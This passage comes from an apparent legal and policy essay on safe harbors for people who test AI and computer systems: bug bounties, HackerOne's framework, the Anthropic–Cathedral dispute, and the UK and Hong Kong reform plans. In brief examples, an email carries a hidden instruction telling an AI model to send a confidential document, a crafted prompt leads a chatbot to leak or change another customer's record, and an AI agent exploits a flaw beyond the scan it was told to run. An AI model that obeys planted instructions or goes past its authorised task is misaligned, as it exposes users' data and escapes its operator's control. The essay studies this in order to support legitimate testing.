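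In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports about misuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme therefore covers some of the work that security promises leave out. According to SecurityBrief UK, it covers ways of evading account suspensions and outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, but excludes some general bypasses of the content policy. Participants who test risks in connections between a model and outside tools must also obey the tool providers' terms. OpenAI's separate policy for cataloguing security flaws excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to other channels.

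A bounty matters more now that OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". A tester who follows the rules of the Safety Bug Bounty can argue that OpenAI solicited the work. Someone who tests a chatbot's dosing advice on her own initiative has a weaker argument, even though the error she is looking for could hurt more people than a leak of proprietary information. Who is protected then depends on which flaws the developer thinks matter.

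### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt instead of drafting their own (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne has also offered the Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional security research since 2022.

HackerOne's older framework uses the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research. The new one protects "Good Faith AI Research", which HackerOne says includes tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. A jailbreak can therefore qualify even if the tester hasn't broken into a system. HackerOne doesn't require testers to have any qualification or affiliation.

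A company that adopts HackerOne's framework recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it, and grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid it. These commitments closely match the legal promises that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but HackerOne does not list a promise to keep accounts open. A suspended researcher could cite the exemption to argue that they had not breached the terms, but would still have no account.

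If a third party brings a claim over authorised research, the adopting company must support the researcher. The company cannot make the third party drop the claim, but evidence from the system's owner that it had authorised the work could help a great deal in a hacking case.

The promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Adopting it does not change which systems the company's programme covers. If a company displays the safe harbor badge on its programme page but lists only its website as open to testing, a researcher who tests its chatbot is outside the programme.

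HackerOne rejects giving the company sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says the two should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practices and standards. The company also may not withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement, unless there is clear evidence of bad faith, in which case HackerOne reasons that protection never applied. HackerOne does not name anyone to rule on whether the evidence is clear, so a determined company could end up with much the same power as if it had sole discretion, though it would have to argue its case.

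HackerOne switches on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once a company opts in, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes the promise a little more stable than a policy that a developer can rewrite at any time. HackerOne also tells companies that adopting it could benefit them under some privacy laws, because a statement that the research was authorised may help to show that a tester's access to data was not a breach they have to report.

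The launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among HackerOne's customers, but a customer can run a bounty programme without adopting either safe harbor. The fields for both are blank in the record of Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026, which suggests that the company had adopted neither. HackerOne had marked an older Anthropic programme, now closed, as covered by the Gold Standard, under which companies should not reserve sole discretion over whether a researcher acted in good faith. But Anthropic's rules on the same page reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision.

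### A standard report for AI flaws

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know what to put in a report and whom to send it to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others, covers how third parties disclose flaws in general-purpose AI and proposes a standard report. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations it based its AI framework on.

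Security researchers already report flaws in fixed formats. Anthropic, for example, asks for the flaw's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, and supporting evidence such as screenshots. Reports of AI flaws also need the model version, the date and the number of attempts, because a model may give a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts.

A developer that receives the pharmacist's exact prompts, the number of attempts and the model version can check her claim without knowing anything about her. The format also makes her more accountable, because an exaggerated claim is easier to expose when the report includes the steps to test it. A shared format would also save work, since one prompt may defeat several companies' models, and Anthropic asks people who find such a flaw to report it separately to each affected company.

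A detailed jailbreak report also records how the tester broke the usage policy, and the format itself cannot protect the tester. Testers therefore have more reason to fill in the report fully where the developer has promised not to punish them.

### Vetted access to restricted models

Developers also use status to decide who may work with their most capable models. A model that is good at finding security holes is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a developer may withhold it from the public or make it refuse certain requests, then relax these limits for people the developer has vetted.

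Companies differ in the proof they require. OpenAI considers the partner's identity, proposed use, safeguards and commitments when it makes exceptions to its usage policies, and Anthropic applies eligibility criteria to users who want adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity or life-science work. Anthropic's public bug bounty requires much less: participants must create their test accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne and attach their HackerOne name to the requests they send. This lets Anthropic link activity to a particular tester without requiring a degree or an employer.

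Vetted access can come with limits on what researchers may say. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations use its restricted Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. The original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the terms to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, open-source developers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Under the earlier terms, a partner that found a serious flaw was less free to warn people about it than an independent researcher without access to Mythos.

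Testers can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took away good defensive tools without a good reason.

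Passing a developer's checks gives a researcher permission to use a model but not legal immunity. The developer can permit attacks on its own systems but not on anyone else's, so a vetted researcher who uses a less restricted model to enter another company's server without permission can face the same lawsuit or prosecution as an unvetted one. The researcher also needs a separate promise for protection against the developer itself, because permission to use the model for one project may not cover a test that goes beyond it.

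### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral had a dispute over a test carried out under Anthropic's bug bounty. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months before. According to Inc. Russia, the startup reported its findings to Anthropic in early October and also notified the makers of the software involved.

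According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then turned to third-party business software that Anthropic uses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. They reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

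Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, some of which held contact details and basic account records for customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

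The disagreement is mainly about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules, did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

Several of Anthropic's rules of 7 May bear on these claims:

| Rule | How it applies |
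|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it | Cathedral says it kept to a minimum. Anthropic could answer that a single record would have proved access. |
| Avoid the content of communications and other data, unless access is inadvertent | Cathedral reached chat messages and transcripts, so it would have to explain why this was inadvertent. |
| Report any data accessed inadvertently | Anthropic says the account it received was incomplete. |
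| Test for the sole purpose of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic | Cathedral also wrote a report meant as a warning to American companies. |
| Tell no third party about a flaw without Anthropic's written confirmation | Cathedral told the software makers, and a draft of its report reached *The Washington Post*. |

The rules may permit some of what Cathedral did. They let participants combine several flaws in one report to demonstrate their impact, which implies that a tester may sometimes continue after first proving a flaw. They also allow researchers to report similar flaws in other organisations' services, so telling the software makers may have been proper. Telling the newspaper is harder to justify unless Anthropic had agreed.

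The "sole purpose" rule raises the problem that GitHub saw in the copyright exemption. People close to the matter said Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading American AI developers, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s reporting. Cathedral also sells security tools and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so exposing a weakness at a famous AI company was good publicity. Read literally, the rule would exclude many professional testers, since most hope to gain a reputation or a client from their work. A "main purpose" rule would be easier for honest testers to meet.

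It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise not to sue covered the software. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, even under an Anthropic domain. The bounty rules refer to "Anthropic's systems", but they also say the company may pay $100 for some flaws that third parties fix. The data belonged to Anthropic and the software came from its suppliers, so a tester could reasonably have thought the two documents differed on whether the software was covered. HackerOne's promise would leave a similar doubt, because it depends on what the adopting company owns or controls.

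Cathedral's finding is credible despite the argument over its conduct. Anthropic confirmed the access. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request and said that the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. His opinion does not settle whether Cathedral behaved properly. The larger claim about national security depends more on judgement, and both companies had a stake in it because Cathedral was selling protection and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

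Under its own rules, Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith and therefore whether the promise not to sue applies. HackerOne, which runs the platform, has published a fairer approach to such disputes, but Anthropic is one of its customers. A court could decide only if Anthropic or one of the software makers sued. Prosecutors could apply the Justice Department's definition of good faith, but only to decide whether to bring a charge, not whether Cathedral had followed a private company's rules.

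Whether Cathedral's disclosure was complete should be easier to determine than Cathedral's motive. An independent reviewer could compare Cathedral's report with Anthropic's logs, which would show much of what Cathedral did on Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic's rules do not provide for such a reviewer.

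## The United Kingdom's plan to protect only accredited security researchers

In the United Kingdom, a person who enters a computer without its owner's permission commits an offence, even if they only want to warn the owner about a flaw. The government has promised to add a statutory defence for security researchers to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In May 2026, people who knew the details of the plan told reporters that only British nationals accredited by one professional body could use the defence. About 300 people held that accreditation.

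### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

Parliament passed the act largely because of a break-in in the mid-1980s at Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who has long argued for reform, recalls the episode in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024). Professional hackers and a technology journalist got into the system, and appeal judges overturned their forgery convictions because no existing offence fitted what they had done. Parliament then created a new offence to cover it.

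Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to make a computer do anything with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor the consent of someone who does. The prosecution does not have to prove damage or a bad motive. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, warned MPs that the act therefore puts defenders at legal risk for routine investigative steps, according to CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026). CyberUp, a coalition drawn mostly from the security industry, has campaigned to change the act since 2020.

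A test is a crime only if it is done without consent, so the act is mainly a problem for people who test uninvited or go further than their invitation allows.

A person who types prompts into their own chatbot account has consent to use the model, so most AI red-teaming is unlikely to break the act. But British courts have read consent quite narrowly. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled that an American Express employee who could look at some customers' accounts had no authority, for the purposes of the act, to look at others. A tester who got a company's AI assistant to reveal another customer's records might be in a similar position.

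Prosecutors can decide that prosecuting a case is not in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that one researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about having entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The article also reports the industry's complaint that nobody can get insurance or instruct staff based on such an assurance. The assurance is weaker than the US Justice Department's charging policy, which at least publicly explains what prosecutors mean by good faith.

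An investigation can also frighten a researcher even if it doesn't lead to a charge. Police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly linked his research to WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. In Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, Whittaker said reform would let him look at things in more detail without worrying about committing a breach.

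### From the pledge to the National Security Bill

Governments had considered reform several times before. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, lists a review that the home secretary announced in 2021, amendments rejected in the Lords in 2022, and a 2023 report by Sir Patrick Vallance that recommended a statutory defence. Labour had proposed a public-interest defence while in opposition, but in January 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, rejected amendments to create a statutory defence, warning that they could open a loophole.

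On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a statutory defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities" (quoted in CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*). Jarvis said researchers would have to meet certain safeguards, but did not specify them.

MPs tried to get more detail in February 2026, while working on a separate bill about the security of essential services. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records their exchanges with the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan. He said the question was how to reform the act, not whether to, and that a workable defence would have to apply across the whole economy. When an MP asked what counted as ethical vulnerability research, Narayan did not want to give a technical definition. American officials began with such a definition, which let them protect people regardless of who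 they were.

A week later, in the Lords, the government whip Lord Katz described a limited defence for "trusted cyber security researchers", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. Officials had briefed more than 100 stakeholders, including security companies and owners of computer systems. Katz reported strong support for reform and clear calls to make the defence workable for a range of researchers.

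In the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, the government included reform of the act in a National Security Bill. It published no draft. According to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*, the government expected to introduce the bill later in the year. The bill would also create Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which could restrict the activities of people the authorities consider a continuing cyber threat.

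The bill had still not appeared in July, when CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* described it as forthcoming. It is separate from the National Security (State Threats) Bill, which peers were already amending in June (Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026)). The public knows about the conditions only from the May briefings, and the bill's final wording may differ.

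### The conditions in the plan

According to The Record's sources, a researcher would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The researcher must be a British national with an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.
- The activity must be scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- The researcher must stop as soon as they identify a vulnerability.
- The researcher must do the test personally and may not direct others to do it.

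The nationality and accreditation conditions limit who can use the defence, while the others restrict conduct. A French researcher in Manchester could not use the defence even after passing the same professional assessment as a British colleague.

Scanning means sending requests to internet addresses and recording which machines respond and what software they seem to run. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys do this continuously from outside British jurisdiction and publish searchable results. A British researcher can often look up these results instead of scanning, so the plan would mostly protect work that others already do.

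The ministers' proposal also applies only to section 1 of the act. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Some old industrial equipment crashes when it receives unexpected requests, so an accredited researcher whose scan stopped a pump could still be charged under section 3, though a prosecutor would have to prove intent or recklessness.

The Record's anonymous sources inferred that the government had designed the reform mainly to reduce its own legal exposure. They described meetings at which officials acknowledged that the act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Centre replied that its activities comply with the law, and would not say how many of its staff hold chartered status. In its published reply, the Home Office neither confirmed nor denied the conditions, but said it was still refining the proposal.

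### How many people could use the defence

Officials told The Record's sources that about 300 people held the accreditation. The government puts employment in the cybersecurity sector at nearly 70,000, so the defence would be open to about 0.4% of the workforce. Covering a tenth of the sector would require more than twenty times as many accredited people.

The percentage is only a rough guide to how many researchers the plan would leave out. Many of the 70,000 sell software, write policies or work only on their employers' systems, and would never need the defence. But some of the 300 may do no scanning or may not be British. The 70,000 also excludes most students, hobbyists and academics who look for flaws, although they are among those most likely to test without an invitation.

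### What the accreditation shows

The UK Cyber Security Council received a royal charter in 2022. It is the only body that can confer chartered status on cybersecurity professionals, similar to the status of a chartered accountant or engineer. It also awards lower titles to people earlier in their careers, but it is unclear from The Record's account whether one of these would be enough for legal protection. Licensed professional bodies assess the candidates, who pay for assessment and registration. Title holders agree to follow a code of ethics and can lose their title for serious misconduct.

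Because the accreditation can be withdrawn, it is more useful for accountability than a degree, which universities rarely revoke. A researcher who lied about a finding or misused data could lose the title and could then no longer use the defence. A researcher without a title has less to lose professionally, though a court can punish either for a crime.

The title says less about whether a particular finding is true, since a competent person can misread a scan.

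### What a tester could not confirm

In a hypothetical case, a chartered tester scans a water company's website and finds that the server reports running version 4.2 of a file-sharing program. A public database lists a flaw in that version that lets anyone download files without a password. Under the plan, the tester would have to stop there.

The tester could not tell whether the flaw was present, because suppliers sometimes repair an old version without changing its number. One harmless request that would succeed only if the flaw existed would settle the question, but sending it would mean going beyond the scan and gaining access without permission. The tester also could not see whether the exposed files were customers' bank details or leaflets about saving water, or whether they contained a password to the systems that control the pumps.

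The water company would then receive a message saying that it might have a problem of unknown seriousness. Industry professionals told The Record that such a report is nearly worthless, because system owners routinely want proof before they act. That seems a little too strong, since a company with a good security team could authorize and run the check itself in a few minutes. But such companies are less likely to leave an old version running, and a company that receives dozens of unconfirmed warnings has reason to ignore them.

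The stopping rule also prevents the tester from producing a proof that the water company could repeat, so the company has to decide how far to trust the tester's credential, which is a weaker basis for judgment than evidence. Anthropic's disclosure policy, by comparison, lets researchers exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists, which limits harm and still gives the company receiving the report something to check.

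Matching version numbers can only find flaws that are already known. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that researchers had hoped for a defence covering good-faith research, but that the much narrower proposal dealt only with scanning for known vulnerabilities.

### AI agents and AI red-teaming

The personal-testing rule would stop chartered professionals from lending their title to unaccredited staff. It would also rule out the usual way of running a security company, in which senior people supervise juniors and automated tools. Other chartered professions, such as accountancy, allow members to delegate work and hold the supervisor responsible for it.

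"Personally" is harder to define when software does the work. Nobody scans the internet by hand, so an accredited tester who starts a program with a fixed list of requests presumably does the scan personally. An AI agent, however, chooses its own next step. If a tester asks one to look for weaknesses in the water company's server, it may notice the old version and try exploiting the flaw. The tester has then arguably directed something else to do the test, and the agent has gone past the point where the work should have stopped. The Record reports that the proposals do not address whether the defence would cover activity by an AI system.

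The tester might not always need the defence, because Section 1 requires intention and knowledge. A person who told an agent only to scan could argue that they never intended it to go further, but a person who told it to find and confirm flaws could not. The tester's instructions and the agent's logs would be better evidence than a professional title.

Sabeen Malik of Rapid7, which sells security software, told Computer Weekly that defenders need automated scanning and red-teaming by AI agents because attackers already use AI to find flaws faster than human teams can deal with them. Malik called a public-interest defence the minimum. Rapid7 would gain from a law that made such tools easier to use, but the practical point holds. Criminals ignore a rule that requires an accredited person behind each test, while defenders who follow it can work only as fast as about 300 people.

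Testing AI systems themselves falls even further outside the plan. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming emails and can open the company's files. A tester checks for prompt injection by sending an email with a hidden instruction to reply with a confidential document. The tester cannot tell from a version number whether the assistant will obey. If the document arrives, the tester has identified the flaw and exploited it at the same time, so a rule requiring them to stop between the two makes little sense. The tester could reduce the harm by asking for a harmless file, but the test would still go beyond scanning.

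The defence would also do little to protect the pharmacist who checks a chatbot's dosing advice from her own account, even if she were chartered, because a criminal charge is not her main risk.

### The case for a narrow defence

The government's main concern is that criminals would use a broad defence as cover. In the March debate, Lord Fuller warned of a "hacker's charter" and, in Parallel Parliament's excerpt, said the law must not let people with "malevolent intent" escape while the economy is under attack. Jarvis had taken a milder line in a written answer the month before, saying any change should be proportionate, include strong safeguards against misuse and leave the police able to act against cybercriminals (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)).

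Accreditation has the advantage of being quick to check. A police officer can look someone up in a professional register in minutes, before seizing any computers, while disproving an intruder's claim to have been testing security may take months. A chartered title might have helped someone in Whittaker's position when the police came to the door. System owners also have some reason to prefer a small group of known testers, since clumsy testing can interrupt a service.

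However, checking a researcher's title does not show what the researcher was doing. A chartered researcher could scan a competitor's systems to sell the results, and only a condition on conduct or purpose would exclude this. Once the law contains such a condition, accreditation adds less. Criminals would also struggle to use a defence that required them to persuade a court they had acted in the public interest, especially if they had copied data or demanded money.

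The industry argues that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because countries do not usually publish lists of failed prosecutions, and CyberUp itself described Germany as still drafting its reform in January 2026.

### The case against an accreditation requirement

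Experts consulted by The Record called the requirement "pay to play". It could exclude bug bounty hunters, academics, hobbyists and people at small companies, who account for a significant proportion of the vulnerabilities reported worldwide. A large company can pay for its staff to become accredited and give them time to prepare. A student who finds one flaw a year has little reason to seek accreditation and, without it, may well keep quiet about the flaw.

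Ellis objected to any exemption based on a person's job or certificates because it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". If two people sent the same request to the same server for the same reason, only the one with the title would have a defence. Ellis also thought the requirement would hold back the development of skills. Candidates need experience to earn a senior title, but they could not lawfully gain it through this kind of uninvited research until they had the title.

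Industry bodies say that some British firms already get round the law by sending sensitive research through countries with clearer rules. A defence for 300 people would probably not change that, because the research these firms move abroad is likely to involve more than scanning.

RUSI describes another use of accreditation, in which the government would authorise accredited firms to conduct operations in tiers, beginning with reconnaissance of attackers' infrastructure. Accrediting the firm would let senior staff supervise juniors and would make an organisation with money and a reputation answerable for mistakes, but it would not help people who work alone.

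### CyberUp's four principles

CyberUp's alternative treats professional standing as one consideration among several. CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) sets out four principles for deciding whether someone's actions were defensible:

| Principle | What a court would consider |
|---|---|
| Harm and benefit | Whether the benefits of the activity outweighed the potential harm |
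| Proportionality | Whether the person took reasonable steps to minimise harm |
| Intent | Whether the person acted honestly and in good faith |
| Competence | The person's qualifications, accreditation or professional memberships |

A self-taught tester who sent the water company's server one harmless request, looked at no files and reported the result privately would do well on the first three. Their lack of a qualification would count against them, but a court could decide that the care they took mattered more. Section 1201(g) of the US Copyright Act also makes training one factor for a court to weigh, and its effect is just as hard to predict.

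CyberUp has not always been clear about whether competence is optional. The January submission lists qualifications as one factor to consider. In Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), published in April, researchers could use the defence as long as they followed all four principles, and their qualifications and memberships should show that they were suitably equipped. Read strictly, the April version would bring back a status condition, though it would accept more kinds of proof than a single title. Some supporters may be comfortable with that, perhaps including Crest International, a cybersecurity accreditation association that has backed the campaign since 2023.

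CyberUp's draft wording for the act would give a defence to anyone who proved that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. It does not mention competence. The defence would apply to section 3 as well as section 1, so a scan that accidentally crashed a machine could qualify. The draft would also redefine unauthorised access so that a person would not commit the offence if they reasonably believed the owner would have agreed, had the owner known the circumstances.

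The last change could matter more to careful testers than the defence itself, because prosecutors would have to prove more and police would have less reason to open an investigation. It would help a tester whose target had welcomed similar reports before. It would help much less if the company had publicly forbidden testing, as OpenAI does in its usage policies, because the tester could hardly claim to believe the company would have agreed.

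CyberUp says its defence would also protect researchers from unjust civil lawsuits, but the draft refers only to criminal charges. A company could still sue for breach of contract.

In February 2026, the Conservative opposition proposed a clause that defined ethical research by conduct, though it would only have ordered a review. The definition covered access, authorised or not, that aims to find vulnerabilities and improve the resilience of essential services and certain digital providers. Researchers would need no credential, but could share their findings only with the people responsible for the system's security. Under that rule, a tester whose warning was ignored by a water company could not take it to a newspaper, and other researchers could not check the result.

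Portugal already protects security researchers who follow rules of conduct, and Hong Kong's law reform commission has proposed combining such rules with accreditation. CyberUp cites both as evidence that Britain is falling behind.

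## Hong Kong's proposal: accreditation, genuine purpose and reasonable conduct

The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, a government-appointed body that proposes changes to the law, recommends two defences in *Cyber-Dependent Crimes and Jurisdictional Issues* (2026) for testers who enter computers without permission. One is for accredited security practitioners who have a genuine security purpose and act reasonably. The other is for researchers and doesn't require accreditation. The Commission consulted the public and published the arguments it heard, whereas Britain's plan to protect only accredited researchers became known through anonymous sources.

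### The proposed offence

In Hong Kong, accessing a computer in order to commit a crime or deceive someone already carries up to five years in prison. Breaking in remotely without any such aim carries only a fine. The Commission recommends a new offence to cover these break-ins, with a maximum of two years in prison. It modelled the offence on section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, so prosecutors would not have to prove a bad motive.

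Some IT organisations asked for the offence to require malice, because it might otherwise cover ordinary penetration testing (trying to break into a system to assess its security). The Commission refused, partly relying on English law reformers' 1989 argument that a computer's owner has to investigate every intrusion, however trivial, and that this is expensive whatever the intruder's motive.

One past case suggests how the Commission sees people who find flaws uninvited. An airline passenger found he could see other passengers' details by changing the last two characters of the web address of his electronic boarding pass. Prosecutors charged him under the existing law but then offered no evidence, and he agreed to be bound over for a year, in effect promising good behaviour. The Commission accepts that the airline's security was inadequate but still considers the charge justifiable, since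 an ordinary user could not expect the airline to have authorised such access.

### The 2022 consultation

In July 2022 the Commission's cybercrime sub-committee asked whether the law should include a defence for people who access systems for cybersecurity purposes, and whether to limit it to those accredited by a recognised body. It also asked how accreditation might work, including whether practitioners should have to keep up their training and who should be able to see the list of those accredited. Legislators could instead write the requirements for security professionals into the act, without an accreditation system.

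The consultation drew 65 submissions. An overwhelming majority of those who addressed the question wanted some defence for security work, and a clear majority favoured accreditation. The Commission gives no exact count, and most of the supporters it describes are organisations, such as government departments, business groups and IT bodies. Hobbyists had less reason to follow a law reform consultation, so the results are weak evidence of what they wanted.

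Hong Kong's Consumer Council argued that accreditation would make it easy to identify who could use the defence. It suggested a statutory scheme that would admit only "fit and proper" people and require continuing education. Some IT bodies expected long-term benefits from a properly recognised profession. One wanted the accrediting body to be able to strike off members who broke its ethical or professional standards, if it followed due process. A few preferred a lighter scheme requiring practitioners only to register before carrying out penetration tests.

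Among the opponents, one IT organisation said the defence would create a "privileged class" and should be open to everyone. Another doubted that a defence was necessary, because a written contract with the client normally sets out what a tester may do. That is true of invited testers, but someone who finds a flaw in a stranger's system has no such contract. Two IT bodies opposed accreditation, arguing that a statutory scheme could not keep up with technology, would make recruitment harder, and might discourage the hobbyists who look for flaws in open-source software.

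The Commission responded to the "privileged class" objection by saying that accreditation would impose obligations as well as give protection. This is a fair point about people who get accredited, but it doesn't answer the complaint of those who cannot, who would risk prison without having the defence.

The Commission accepts that Hong Kong is short of security specialists and that accreditation could worsen the shortage, increase competition for staff and make security services more expensive. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief on safeguarding information security* (2026) describes the government's efforts to recruit such specialists from abroad.

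### The three parts of the security defence

A defendant would have to satisfy all three conditions:

1. **Accreditation.** The defendant must be an accredited cybersecurity practitioner. The Commission's reason is that unauthorised access is intrusive, so the people who do it should have both expertise and integrity.
2. **Genuine purpose.** The defendant must have acted for a genuine cybersecurity purpose. The Commission's example is an accredited practitioner who looks through his daughter's phone. He could not use this defence, though he might have a separate one for protecting children.
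3. **Reasonable conduct.** The defendant's conduct must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. If an owner had refused permission and the practitioner was a former employee or a competitor, the practitioner would need a convincing explanation for going ahead.

The Commission left the details of accreditation to the government. Officials could set up a statutory authority with its own entry requirements or recognise members of reputable professional bodies, including international ones. The Commission expects a stricter scheme to mean fewer practitioners and higher costs. The choice would also determine how many people the defence protects, so the proposal is hard to compare with Britain's.

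The Commission's jurisdiction rules make foreign qualifications important. Hong Kong courts could try someone who accessed a computer from abroad if the victim was a company doing business in Hong Kong and the act was also a crime where the person did it. A tester in another country might therefore need the defence, and would have a better chance of getting it if Hong Kong recognised international bodies.

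### A code of ethics as evidence

The Commission says accreditation should not be conclusive. It quotes the Hong Kong Federation of Women Lawyers and a business group, which both thought that accreditation could be initial evidence of a good reason for access but that a court should examine what the person did. The Commission uses this argument to add conditions on purpose and conduct, so an accredited practitioner can still be guilty. The same argument could equally support letting unaccredited people prove a good purpose in some other way, but under the Commission's recommendation they cannot use the security defence at all.

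The Commission looked to the legal profession for a model of discipline. The Law Society and the Bar Association have a statutory duty to oversee the conduct of solicitors and barristers, who can face sanctions for poor work or unethical behaviour. The government could give existing professional bodies a similar duty over security practitioners. A practitioner who misused data could then face professional discipline even if prosecutors decided not to bring a case.

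The accrediting body might also publish a code of ethics, which the Commission says a court could consult when deciding whether a defendant had behaved reasonably. Compliance would be evidence of reasonable conduct, not a condition of the defence. Suppose the code tells practitioners to report a flaw within two days, and someone takes three because the owner's contact details were wrong. They would not automatically lose the defence, as they might if the law required full compliance. A practitioner who followed every rule could still lose it if the court thought the test was reckless.

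A code can serve as evidence even when the defendant does not belong to the body that wrote it. The Commission mentions codes only in connection with accredited practitioners, but its research defence also includes a reasonableness test, and a court could sensibly consult the same code when applying it. This would help AI testers from outside the security profession, who could show that they had worked to a respected standard without joining a professional body. But no body could expel them for breaking the code, so it would do less to hold them accountable.

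### The defence for research

Several IT bodies asked the Commission to exempt research on tester-owned devices or on targets in a controlled environment. The Commission went further and recommended a defence for anyone who gains access for a genuine educational, scientific or research purpose. The access must be reasonable and no more than the purpose requires. The Commission gives the example of a researcher or practitioner who wants to find out how many computers in Hong Kong are unprotected.

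The recommendation does not require accreditation, an academic post or institutional affiliation. The Commission's discussion of another proposed offence, supplying tools for cybercrime, supports this reading. The Commission says a similar research defence can cover amateurs who create or acquire a harmful program for their own study, and observes that security practitioners often start out as amateurs.

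Some press coverage has confused the two defences. 萧 (2026), in *法改会倡立法规范5类电脑网络罪行*, lists a "genuine cybersecurity purpose" among the defences open to unaccredited practitioners. The Commission's text requires both accreditation and that purpose, so an unaccredited tester would have to rely on the research defence or one of the general defences.

The research defence also applies to fewer offences:

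| Proposed offence | Security defence | Research defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a program or data | Accredited practitioners | Anyone with a genuine research purpose |
| Interference with data or a computer system | Accredited practitioners | None |
| Supplying tools for cybercrime, or possessing them in order to supply them | Accredited practitioners, their assistants and people they authorised beforehand | Anyone with a genuine research purpose, including amateurs |

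### Two testers and a chatbot

Suppose an insurance company in Hong Kong runs an AI chatbot that can look up customers' policies. A university lecturer and a self-taught tester with no employer in the field both suspect that a crafted prompt will make it reveal another customer's record. Each finds a friend who is also a customer and agrees to take part. Each then logs in to their own account, gets the chatbot to show the friend's record, stops, and sends the company the prompts.

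The friend's agreement reduces the harm, but it probably does not authorise the access, because the company controls the database. If prosecutors brought charges, neither tester could use the security defence without accreditation. The lecturer's doctorate would make no difference unless the government chose to recognise it.

Both could use the research defence on the same terms. The lecturer might find it easier to prove a genuine purpose, with a research proposal and university ethics approval to show the court. The self-taught tester could offer a plan written before the test and a complete log of the prompts. The lecturer's status would help, but only as evidence. If either had copied 500 records when one was enough to prove the flaw, the court could find the access excessive.

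Now suppose the prompt makes the chatbot change the friend's postal address. Altering data falls under the interference offence, to which neither the lecturer nor the self-taught tester has a research defence. An accredited practitioner could still use the security defence, though the court might ask why reading the record was not enough. The maximum sentence would also rise from two years to 14 if the case went to a higher court.

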